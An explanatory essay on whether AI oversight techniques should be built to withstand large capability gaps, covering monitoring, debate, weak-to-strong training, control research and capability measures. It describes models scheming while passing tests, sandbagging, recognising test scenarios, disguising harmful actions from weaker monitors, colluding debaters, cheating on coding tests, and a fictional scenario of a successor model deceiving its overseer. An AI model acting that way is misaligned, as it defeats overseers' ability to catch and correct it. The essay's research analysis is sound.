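# Whether safety techniques should be designed to withstand large capability gaps between AI systems

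## What a capability gap between AI systems is, and which safety techniques depend on it

AI developers now use AI systems to check other AI systems. For example, models write more code than people can read, and some of it is hard for people to follow, so a second model reads it and reports anything that looks wrong. How well this works depends partly on the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between the two systems. Researchers disagree about how large a gap to plan for. Some safety techniques assume near-parity, meaning that the two systems are equally capable or nearly so, while others are meant to work even when the checker is much less capable than the system it checks.

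Suppose a developer sets a newly trained model to work on the company's own code, and must choose either last month's model or a two-year-old model to review that work. Last month's model can probably follow everything the new one writes. But the two were trained in much the same way, so if the new model has learned to hide its mistakes or has aims of its own, last month's model may too. The older model is probably too weak to carry out a serious deception, and the developer has had two years to learn its quirks, but it may approve a flaw that it can't understand. Choosing last month's model assumes that the reviewer should be nearly as capable as the model it reviews, while choosing the older one makes sense only if the review still works across a large capability gap.

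The overseer is the AI that judges, monitors or trains another AI, and the overseen system is the AI being judged, monitored or trained. A trusted model is one that its developer is confident is not working against them, usually because the model is too weak to do so. Scalable oversight is the set of methods that weaker supervisors, human or AI, use to supervise more capable systems. Usage of this last term varies a little. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) refers to a human "or otherwise weak" evaluator, while Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, mean weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones.

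Companies already make both choices in the example, or similar ones. In March 2026 OpenAI described using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then a recent model, to monitor its internal coding agents, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes monitors weaker than the models they watch. OpenAI now also monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward), partly with reviewer models that examine reasoning and tool use, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

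### The gap between AI and people is a different gap

Much of this work stems from the worry that humans will not be able to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, as Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote in 2023. Their team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human level to do the supervising. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts that plan and reports that AI companies have effectively conceded that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI improves itself.

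The gap between humans and an AI system differs from the gap between two AI systems in at least one way that matters for design. A developer can narrow the gap between AI systems by choosing a newer model as the overseer, or widen it by choosing an older one, but it has no such choice about human ability.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2026) studies deception between language models of unequal ability and treats the disparity as a proxy for the gap between people and a superintelligence they oversee. That is reasonable while no superintelligence exists to test, but language models and people may differ in more than their level of ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that language models resemble one another, and so do human brains, so a single scale of ability ranks the members of either group fairly well. The scale works much worse for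 comparing models with people, so a weak model may not fail as an overseer in the same ways a person would.

Two other shortfalls can look like a capability gap. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) describes companies that have a capable monitor but lack the logs or tool records it needs, which is a problem of access. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company with an excellent overseer could still have a large oversight gap if it rarely used that overseer.

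### Four arrangements

An AI-to-AI gap matters in four arrangements, and a technique can be tolerant of it in one and fragile in another.

Every day, AI companies use one model to monitor another. The monitor reads what the other model did, often along with its written reasoning, and flags suspicious cases for people to review. The method can be used with capability gaps of different sizes, as the OpenAI and Anthropic examples show, but the monitor must be able to recognise a bad action when it reads one. As the gap widens, the monitor misses more bad actions, which can harm the developer, its customers, or third parties whose systems an agent has broken into. A weak monitor can also flag harmless work it doesn't understand, which takes up reviewers' time.

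The capability gap is a problem here only when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. Engels and colleagues leave out the case of a stronger overseer, because a developer with a trusted model that strong would not need special methods.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. *LLM Wardens* (2026) lists it among the proposed answers to AI that outperforms its evaluators. The competition is meant to bring out information the judge would have missed alone. The judge only has to tell which argument stood up to attack, not find the answer, so the method should tolerate some capability gap between judge and debaters. If the gap is too large, the judge can't follow the decisive objection even when a debater makes it, and the more persuasive side wins. This harms anyone who relies on the verdict, and if the developer also trains the debaters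 on such verdicts, they learn to persuade the judge whether or not they are right.

Debate experiments often add a gap in information to the gap in ability. Engels and colleagues had two debaters argue for three rounds, then gave the transcript to a judge that could not see the underlying article. A judge's errors in such a test may come from weaker ability or from not having the article.

Debate also relies on the two debaters being about equally capable, because a false claim has to meet an opponent able to expose it. A much stronger debater does little harm when it argues for the truth, but when it argues for a falsehood, the weaker debater loses an argument it should have won, and the judge has no easy way of knowing. A developer who knew in advance whether the stronger debater was arguing for the truth would hardly need the debate. Debate can also fail between equally capable debaters.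 Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue whether or not they are true.

In the remaining arrangement, a weaker model acts as supervisor, supplying the labels or feedback used to train a stronger one. This assumes a gap, since the aim is for the trainee to end up better than its supervisor. *Thinking Out Loud* describes earlier research in which a stronger model outperformed its weaker supervisor, then raises the question of whether the good results might hide stronger models exploiting their supervisors' limits. With a larger gap, the supervisor makes more mistakes on the tasks that matter, and the trainee may learn those mistakes or learn what the supervisor rewards.

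I'd be wrong to treat that as the same kind of failure as a missed alert. 

A monitor that misses a bad action doesn't change the model it watches, and a better monitor may catch the next one. But a teacher model's error becomes part of the model it trains, and everyone who later uses that model is exposed to it. If the trained model then helps train its successor, the error can spread further. Transformer compares this to the telephone game, in which "check your work carefully" turns into "make your work look carefully checked".

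Control research studies how to stay safe even if the most capable model is trying to cause harm. It makes the pessimistic assumption that the only model a developer can trust is much weaker than the model it watches. In *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research predicts that the best trusted models will be a lot more capable than the models available when he wrote, but he thinks it plausible that they won't be, especially if AI advances quickly.

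### How researchers measure the gap

Elo ratings come from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often each will win. Engels and colleagues apply this to oversight by treating it as a game, which the overseer wins if it stops the overseen system from getting its way:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of overseen − rating of overseer) / 400))

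The 400 and the base of 10 are conventions from chess. With a gap of 200 points in favour of the overseen system, the exponent is 200/400, or 0.5. Ten to the power 0.5 is about 3.16. Adding 1 gives 4.16, and 1 divided by 4.16 is about 24%.

| Overseen system's lead in points | 10^(lead/400) | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 36% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 24% |
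| 400 | 10.00 | 9% |

These percentages apply to ratings in the game, not ratings of general ability. Engels and colleagues give every model two game ratings, one for playing overseer and one for playing the overseen side, and relate both to a general rating. They take the general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences between models' answers, and call it an imperfect proxy.

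In this account, the link between general and game ratings has three stretches. Below some minimum of general ability, a model can't play the game and a little more ability doesn't help, just as a slightly more able toddler still loses every game of chess. In the middle stretch, game skill rises in a straight line with general ability. Above some ceiling, more ability adds no skill, just as two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw. The slope of the middle stretch affects how often a weaker overseer wins. If each point of general ability adds half a point of skill in either role, and two equally able models would each win half the time, then a general gap of 400 points becomes a game gap of 200. The overseer then wins 24% of the time, rather than the 9% it would win with a game gap of 400. Real games differ in their slopes and starting points, and some favour the overseer.

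The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures something else. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. The underlying equation is

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Epoch fits all the capabilities and difficulties together, so two models can receive comparable numbers even if they took mostly different tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models mean anything.

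Time horizons measure capability in human working time. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times people on a set of tasks and runs each model around eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The current version, 1.1, has a larger set of tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

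There is no fixed conversion between the three scales. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, but that was observed only for the models of the time, and Epoch warns that other quantities need not rise linearly with its index. There is no similar rule for converting either measure into an overseer's chance of winning.

Even on a single scale, the size of a gap can be hard to state. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase is larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, but it is also just about 1.3 doublings. According to the essay, the ECI has a similar problem, because its intervals depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes. Such measures show fairly well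 which of two models is ahead, but much less well by how much, which is a problem for rules such as "the overseer may be no more than ten points behind".

A single number also doesn't show how a model's skills differ. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (1 would mean that every benchmark put the models in the same order). A general score is therefore useful, but a model can still lead on one skill and trail on another. For example, a model with an overall ECI of 155 can perform in mathematics like one with an ECI of 160. Time horizons have the same limit, since the original tasks all came from software engineering and research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. Oversight depends on how good the overseer is at spotting flaws compared with how good the other system is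 at hiding them. An overseer that is well behind in general might still be close to the other system in this comparison, particularly if its developer trained it to spot flaws.

The developer with two candidate reviewers can't choose between them by comparing their scores alone. It would need to know how fast oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows, and whether a chain of overseers, each only slightly weaker than the system it oversees, could span a gap too large for one overseer. If it relies on debate, it would need to know what the theory still guarantees when one debater is much stronger. It would also want some idea of how large the gaps between real models are, and whether it would notice a large one. Finally, it would need to judge whether a near-equal like last month's model can be trusted, and whether the extra effort of making the old, weaker model work as a reviewer is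 acceptable.

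## The case for assuming small gaps

Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on AI improving without sudden leaps. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) lay out the plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The plan mainly covers systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers agree that supervising a more capable system is difficult, and gets harder as the capability gap widens, but they don't expect a developer to face a wide gap all at once.

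They call this assumption approximate continuity: general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort, with no large jumps relative to those inputs. A developer that puts somewhat more into its next model should get a somewhat better model. Their example of a large jump is going from a chatbot to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete, which would very likely expose some major problem they had failed to foresee.

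Shah and colleagues conclude that their approach "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems". A developer can prepare for the capabilities it expects over the next several scales of model, test its methods as those models arrive, and leave more powerful systems for later. For example, it can strengthen the closed environments its models run in before any model can copy itself out of them. Extrapolating current trends provides enough foresight for this. The plan also includes monitoring and access controls, in case a model turns out to have aims its developer didn't intend.

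That conclusion is directly about how capable a system the methods must handle, not about the capability gap between an overseer and the system it oversees. But if each model is only a little more capable than the one before, a developer that uses the previous model as its overseer will face only a small gap.

Shah and colleagues accept some surprising improvements in AI capabilities, under three conditions. First, no improvement can be so large that a model jumps from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. The harms that worry them most require complex plans, and an unreliable model will probably fail at some step. Second, surprises must be rare enough for the developer to deal with each one using reasonable resources. Third, they must not be too general. For example, a model that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws might still plan too badly to exploit them.

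None of the conditions has a firm threshold. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts planning mostly for smooth progress but complains that it isn't clear how large, frequent or general an advance would have to be to break the assumption. The complaint is fair, because a developer could call almost any surprise tolerable after the fact. Whether the models of 2026 meet the conditions depends partly on where one sets the thresholds.

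### Why large jumps look unlikely

The paper makes four claims in support of approximate continuity, starting with one about the history of technology. When thousands of people try to improve one thing, they split the work into smaller problems. If progress depends on solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the problems can substitute for one another, total progress is a sum of many contributions, and lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. With 100 independent contributions of equal size, the total varies only a tenth as much, relative to its average, as a single contribution does. Real research projects aren't fully independent, so the smoothing is weaker than that.

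The historical record seems to support assuming small gaps. An extensive search by Grace and colleagues, which Shah and colleagues cite, found several advances worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but such cases were rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* likewise finds no good reason to think a large jump in AI is more likely than an extremely low base rate suggests, though it treats the question as open because many thinkers disagree. The low base rate for other technologies would also be of little use if a completely new approach to AI took over, but Shah and colleagues say they would have to rethink their plan in that case anyway.

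Their next claim is that broad measures of AI ability tend to change smoothly. One study they cite predicted average error across 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using 20 times less computing power than the model it was predicting. Another found that a single underlying factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly as training compute increased 100,000-fold. A third result gives weaker support. Its forecasts of overall benchmark scores missed by up to 20 points for models trained with up to ten times more compute than those used to make the forecasts. A developer that expected its next model to score 60% might therefore get one that scores 80%, which is a large error if it used the forecast to choose the model's overseer.

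Progress on individual tasks is less smooth. Researchers use "emergence" to describe abilities that are absent in smaller models but appear in larger ones. Shah and colleagues claim that these jumps are uncommon and rarely take a model from chance to above 90%. They searched the literature and found only a few jumps of that size, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task researchers had picked because language models did badly on it. Both models used roughly ten times more training compute than their predecessors. The size of a jump therefore depends partly on how much the developer increases compute at once, and testing more often, at smaller increases, might have given some warning.

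Some jumps may also come from how researchers score tests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model earns credit only if it gets all ten right. At 80% accuracy per step it solves about 11% of problems, at 90% about 35%, and at 98% about 82%. Steady improvement on each step therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. But the paper acknowledges that this doesn't fully justify assuming small gaps, because in practice people often care about the complete answer, and researchers may only work out which smooth measure to watch after the jump has happened.

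The remaining claim is that specific arguments for future jumps are weak. Shah and colleagues find the threshold argument most compelling: AI might reach a point, such as a level of coherent reasoning, that unlocks many abilities together. They reply that thresholds are common in technology, but large jumps are still rare. For example, step-by-step reasoning outperforms the older method only in models above a certain size, but performance with it improves smoothly with model size.

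Mowshowitz thinks thresholds matter much more than this. Even if capability rises smoothly, behaviour can change abruptly once a new strategy becomes viable. For example, a model might get slightly better at hiding sabotage with each release but attempt it only when it expects to succeed. Its developer might see no attempts for ten releases and then a successful one. A smooth benchmark score is little help in this case unless the developer also measures how good the model is at hiding things.

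Shah and colleagues raise another problem with their own assumption. Someone outside the company might discover a cheap way to get much more out of a model already on the market, giving users abilities that nobody had tested for safety. The overseen system would then become more capable than its overseer without a new training run. Even so, they judge the evidence for approximate continuity to be relatively robust, which seems about right for general ability under ordinary scaling.

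### Reaching a much stronger system in small steps

Small jumps between models help only if a developer can use one model to supervise the next. Iterated amplification, an early proposal for doing this, trains a model on the work of a team that includes copies of that model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes it for tasks too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge.

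Training starts with a model that answers at random. A person answers simple questions alone, and the model learns to copy the answers. The person then takes a slightly harder question, splits it into simple ones, hands those to copies of the model, and combines the results. The model learns to give the combined answer directly, and the person starts again with copies of the improved model. If every question splits into five, four levels of splitting produce 625 small questions, so the model could end up doing the work of a very large team.

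In this scheme, the overseer is a team that stays modestly smarter than the model it trains, because every improvement in the model also improves the team. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the team also inspects the model whenever training changes it. In nested oversight, by contrast, each model, once checked, oversees a somewhat stronger one. Both schemes are meant to produce a very capable system without a large gap between overseer and model at any step.

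Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. It solved them almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program split the questions in place of a person, and the researchers say the results don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. The experiment shows that the training loop can work when good ways of splitting the questions exist. *Safety Cases* (2024) treats modest amplification as intuitively safe, but expects it to preserve a model's safety only up to a point.

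OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to apply the stepwise idea to alignment research itself (the work of making AI systems follow human intentions), using an automated researcher to align superintelligence iteratively. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes aligning the first model able to automate this research, checking the result with the best available tests, and then using a lot of computing power to have that model work out how to align much smarter ones. People would have to align only the first of these systems themselves.

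Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, still makes this argument. In January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the job is to build a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it well. He thinks this is much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, because human experts can read and understand what a human-level researcher does in their own field. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. If so, an overseer can check a system that is somewhat better at the research than the overseer is.

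Leike describes early 2025 models that cheated on coding tests or lied a lot, and reports that Anthropic's models became much better aligned over the following six months. After fairly simple changes to the training data, one group of harmful behaviours fell to almost zero and stayed there. He expects the automated researcher to come from incremental improvements to existing models, so safeguards can improve along with them.

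This is decent evidence that a developer can find and fix problems in a model only somewhat different from the last one. But the measurements came mostly from one AI system probing another while a third judged the outcome, a method Leike himself calls very imperfect. He also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can understand what their models produce, and that they made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in limited assistant roles is very little evidence about far more capable and independent systems.

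In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute have since written out the stepwise plan in order to criticise it. In their version, Agent N and human researchers gather evidence on whether Agent N+1 is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the evidence looks reassuring enough, they deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The hope is that if the gap between agents is small enough, Agent N can do all the extra research its successor requires.

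The plan needs a first agent that isn't scheming, and that may be the easier part. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. Correcting mistakes along the way is harder. In physics, experiments eventually contradict a wrong theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks a safe equivalent, because a developer that wrongly declares Agent N+1 safe may find out only after the agent has done serious damage. Training on human approval also tends to leave the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

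A smaller gap doesn't answer this objection, since an overseer exactly as capable as its successor could still miss a mistake that both would make. But the objection is a prediction about later systems. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current models' research are still relatively easy to catch, and Anthropic caught and fixed bad behaviour in 2025. Testing and correcting at each step has worked while mistakes were visible and survivable, and the stepwise argument depends on them remaining so.

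### Keeping the overseer close

Smooth progress can still be very fast. Approximate continuity relates capability to inputs and makes no promise about dates, as Shah and colleagues stress. The rate of progress has two parts:

capability gained per month = capability gained per unit of research effort × research effort per month

The assumption limits sudden changes only in the capability gained per unit of effort. If AI systems take over the research, effort per month could rise sharply. *Continuity Assumptions* similarly argues that the jump between DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero looks much smaller when measured against learning effort than against time.

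How far this could go is uncertain. Shah and colleagues discuss a simple growth model in which AI systems do all the research, using a fixed stock of computing power. If A is the efficiency of AI software, its growth over time is

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here k is a constant, λ (lambda) reflects how much progress extra research effort produces, and β (beta) reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. The best data come from computer chess, where the estimated ratio of λ to β is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that ratio, the doublings would slow down. Estimates for several other kinds of software have a median above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the need to run experiments, which makes it overestimate growth, and any increase in computing power,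 which makes it underestimate growth. Despite this uncertainty, OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher that can set its own research questions by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

An old overseer model falls behind even when progress is steady. If the best models gain one point a month on some scale of ability, last month's model is one point behind and a two-year-old model is 24 points behind, even though no single release brought a jump. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that the gap between AI capability and the capability of its controls widens whenever AI capability grows faster, however smoothly both grow. A widening gap isn't necessarily large, but a trusted model that never changes will eventually face a large one if progress continues.

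Developers can limit the gap by upgrading the overseer too. Iterated amplification does this automatically, and nested oversight does it each time a checked model takes over as overseer. The gap then stays at roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the time it takes to check a new model and put it to work. If capability rises by one point a month and checking takes two months, the overseer is two points behind. If progress speeds up to three points a month, the developer has to finish checking in about 20 days to keep the gap that small. Upgrading also means giving up an overseer that developers trusted because it was weak and familiar.

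In the podcast interview *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), Daniel Filan asked Albanie, who worked mainly on the assumptions in Google DeepMind's paper, what would happen if the company needed new safety measures every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie replied that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work, while the company kept measuring their research ability and projecting how long its existing protections would hold. He said work would have to stop if the company couldn't make a convincing case that the next step was safe, and he thought it highly plausible that this would become the bottleneck.

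So in a fast-moving period, keeping the gap small may depend on a company's willingness to stop. Mowshowitz expects heavy pressure against stopping and wants companies to commit in advance to who can call a halt, when they must do so, and what happens next.

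## The case for designing for large gaps

A company under pressure may keep training stronger models even after its checks have fallen behind. The gap then becomes large, whatever its safety plan assumed. Some researchers therefore want techniques that would still work in that situation. Their case has four premises:

1. The more capable a model is, the harder it is to be confident that it isn't scheming, so the best trusted model may be much weaker than the best model overall. This is an empirical claim about how well developers can check models.
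2. A trusted model falls further behind with every release unless the developer replaces it. This is simple arithmetic if AI keeps improving, but how soon a developer can find a trustworthy replacement is an empirical question.
3. A developer may misjudge the gap, and a technique that needs a small gap can then fail without warning. How often developers make this mistake is also an empirical question.
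4. Some failures are permanent. Which ones are permanent is mostly an empirical matter, while how much to pay to avoid them is a value judgement.

### Trust and capability pull apart

Redwood Research points out that the easiest way to rule out scheming is to show that a model is too weak to get away with it. A model that can't keep a lie consistent for a page can't run a deception lasting months, so its developer doesn't need to know much about its aims. With a very capable model, the developer needs other evidence. That evidence comes largely from behavioral tests, and a capable schemer would behave well in those too.

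Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and assumes that an honest model always passes the tests. If the model is weak, and a weak schemer would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of scheming to about 0.6%. If the model is strong, and a strong schemer would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9%. The developer therefore learns much less from the same test result when the model is strong.

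In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist worried that a deceptive model might have produced much the same results as those in Anthropic's safety document for Claude 4 Opus. He strongly doubted that the model was deceptive, but very little of that doubt came from the document. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Claude Mythos* that it will keep getting harder to tell an aligned model from one that only looks aligned.

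Evidence from 2026 partly supports the premise. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned release so far, but also as better than earlier models at working around restrictions. In the model's system card (the safety document published with it), quoted in *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card*, Anthropic judged that the model still probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. This shows that the danger from models can rise while their measured behaviour improves, but not that Anthropic had become less confident in its measurements.

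Confidence fell more clearly in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Test results are also harder to interpret if a model knows when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But every model it tested could, when asked, reliably tell the institute's test scenarios from real use. A model that can do this when asked won't necessarily do it unasked, or behave differently because of it, but the possibility makes the good results weaker evidence.

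There is also some evidence against scheming in current models. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt complains that Anthropic's models did sloppy work and oversold it when he used them for difficult tasks that are hard to check. A commenter on the post replies that current models don't strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked. Sloppiness is a reason not to rely on a model as a reviewer, but it isn't evidence that the model is scheming.

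The premise therefore seems right if methods of checking stay the same, but it could fail if they improve faster than models learn to get round them. Anthropic said its monitoring and alignment assessment had improved between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicts in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that arguments from inability will fail within a year. If he is right, the simplest argument for a model's safety will work only for old, weak models.

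### What a weak trusted model would mean

Greenblatt's *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* applies this to future overseers. Developers may be unable to become confident that models much more powerful than those of May 2025, when he published the post, aren't scheming. The best trusted model would then stay at roughly that level no matter how far other models advanced. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible, though he expects trusted models to become much more capable.

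A weak trusted model would also make it harder to study stronger ones. To test a method for detecting misalignment, researchers can train bad behaviour into one copy of a model and see whether the method can distinguish that copy from the original. If the original was already misaligned, the comparison is uninformative, so researchers need to start with a model they trust.

Tests for sandbagging (a model deliberately performing below its ability) can have the same problem. Suppose three trusted models of increasing size score 40%, 50% and 60% on a test. If the next size up scores 45%, it may be sandbagging. But if the new model is far larger than any trusted one, the trend is a poor guide to what it should score.

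Apart from questions of trust, Greenblatt also expects a lot of future safety research to use weak models because computing power will be scarce. Suppose an experiment runs a large model a million times, and AI researchers use another thousand runs of that model to set it up. The AI researchers could instead use ten thousand runs to set up an equally useful experiment on a model that needs a hundredth of the computing power. The total computing power used would fall from 1,001,000 runs of the large model to the equivalent of 20,000. Relying on weak models in this way makes techniques more attractive if there is a principled reason to expect them to carry over to much stronger models.

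But a developer may need to trust a model only for a particular job. Lee (2026), in *Bruce W. Lee's Shortform*, agrees that a trusted AI will often be less capable than the system it audits, but thinks trust limited to a narrow job, such as looking for sabotage, is more achievable than full trust. He also suggests training weaker trusted models for investigative work. A developer might then be able to use a stronger overseer than in Greenblatt's pessimistic case, or make a weak one more effective.

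### Falling further behind

Greenblatt's expectation that trusted models will improve is less reassuring than it sounds. It concerns how capable those models will be, and says nothing direct about how far behind they will be. In general:

change in gap per year = yearly gain of the best model − yearly gain of the best trusted model

If the best model gains 12 points a year on some scale and the best trusted model gains 8, the gap widens by 4 points a year even though trusted models become much more capable. If nobody can find a trustworthy replacement for the current trusted model, the gap widens by 12 points a year.

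Fast progress is bad because the best model gains more capability each year and developers have less time to study each new model before the next one arrives. That is probably why Greenblatt thinks his pessimistic case is more plausible when AI advances quickly, though he doesn't spell out the reason.

Under this premise, a developer keeps its old overseer because no newer model is trustworthy enough. Upgrading the overseer, as someone who favours small gaps would advise, helps only if the checks on newer models are good enough to justify trusting them.

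### Failing without warning

In *Robustness to Scale*, Scott Garrabrant argues that proposals for safe AI should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, as capabilities change. One of his requirements, robustness to relative scale, is that a design shouldn't need its parts to be similarly powerful. In his example, one part of a system suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the first part becomes much stronger than the second, it may find plans that exploit the second's weaknesses.

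Such a failure can be hard to see because the developer relies on the overseer to report problems. Suppose an AI agent takes ten harmful actions each month. In January its overseer catches nine. By June the agent is better at disguising them, and the same overseer catches two. The developer sees fewer reported incidents and may conclude that the agent's behaviour has improved. If the developer believes the capability gap is still small, perhaps because the agent deliberately underperformed on a test, they have little reason to doubt that conclusion.

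A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* is less worried about large gaps, because developers can often measure relative abilities and may have theoretical reasons to expect them to stay close. His own plan needed to assume only that one more training update doesn't make a model much better. That assumption seems safe, since a single update changes a model very little.

Another commenter points out that this doesn't help much when the two sides have different jobs. Training might improve a model faster at writing deceptive plans than at spotting them. An overseer one update behind would then be almost equal to the model in general ability, but much worse at spotting deceptive plans than the model is at writing them. The first commenter agrees that these are the interesting cases, and that such a weak assumption is rarely enough.

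Shah and colleagues argue that users provide another safeguard against surprises, because together they will probably discover a capability that the company missed. But this helps only after the model is released. While a company uses a new model internally for months, far fewer people are looking, and the model may already be working on the company's code or safety research.

### Permanent failures

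Developers accept imperfect checks in most software because they can fix a fault after it appears. The case for designing for large gaps is much stronger where they can't. In his Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI takeover as the end of human sovereignty and self-determination. People would be as unable to stop the AI systems as one person is to stop the US military. He guesses that building AI as fast and easily as possible would carry something like a 50% risk of a takeover, but stresses that any such number is subjective.

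Designing for large capability gaps can make sense even if a developer thinks they are unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the gap is much larger than the developer thinks, and that a technique built for large gaps would then cut the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. The technique therefore cuts the overall chance of disaster by 2 points, which makes it worth using if the disaster would be more than 50 times as bad as the technique's added drawbacks. An AI takeover would certainly be that bad, though a broken website probably wouldn't.

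*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, shows how the four premises could combine. An AI called Agent-3 oversees its successor, Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 knows exactly how to look good to Agent-3, which can't understand Agent-4's internal "language". Agent-3 still finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on certain alignment tasks, as if they had been using some of their intelligence to do those tasks badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal workings also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover.

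None of this is proof, and the probes are known to raise false alarms. The safety team wants to go back from Agent-4 to Agent-3, but the company's leaders hesitate because a rival is only two months behind. The story shows that one generation can be a large gap if progress is fast enough, and that a much weaker overseer might notice something wrong without being able to prove it, though it isn't evidence that any of this will happen.

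### Does a large-gap technique also work across a small gap?

Advocates of large-gap design could strengthen their case further by claiming that their techniques are at least as good as the alternatives at every gap. They might argue that a technique that works when the overseer is far behind should also work when the overseer is close. If the claim is true, a developer would lose no safety by preparing for the harder case.

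The claim holds if the developer replaces the overseer with one that can do everything the old one could, is just as trustworthy, and uses the same procedure. For example, if a technique works because the overseer can recognise stolen passwords in a log, a more capable and equally honest overseer should recognise them too, so the technique keeps whatever protection it had.

But another technique might protect better when the gap is small. Suppose a company wants its two-year-old model to review a new model's code. The old model can't follow a large project, so the company allows only short, simple changes and has the old model review each one separately. This might work even if the new model is far ahead. The new model could still spread a flaw across five changes that each look harmless. Last month's model might have caught the flaw by reading the whole project. It wouldn't help to have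 last month's model review the changes one by one, because it would never see them together.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake:

| Design | Serious flaws caught if the new model is only slightly ahead of last month's | Serious flaws caught if it is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Old model reviews short changes separately | 60% | 60% |
| Last month's model reviews the whole project | 90% | 20% |

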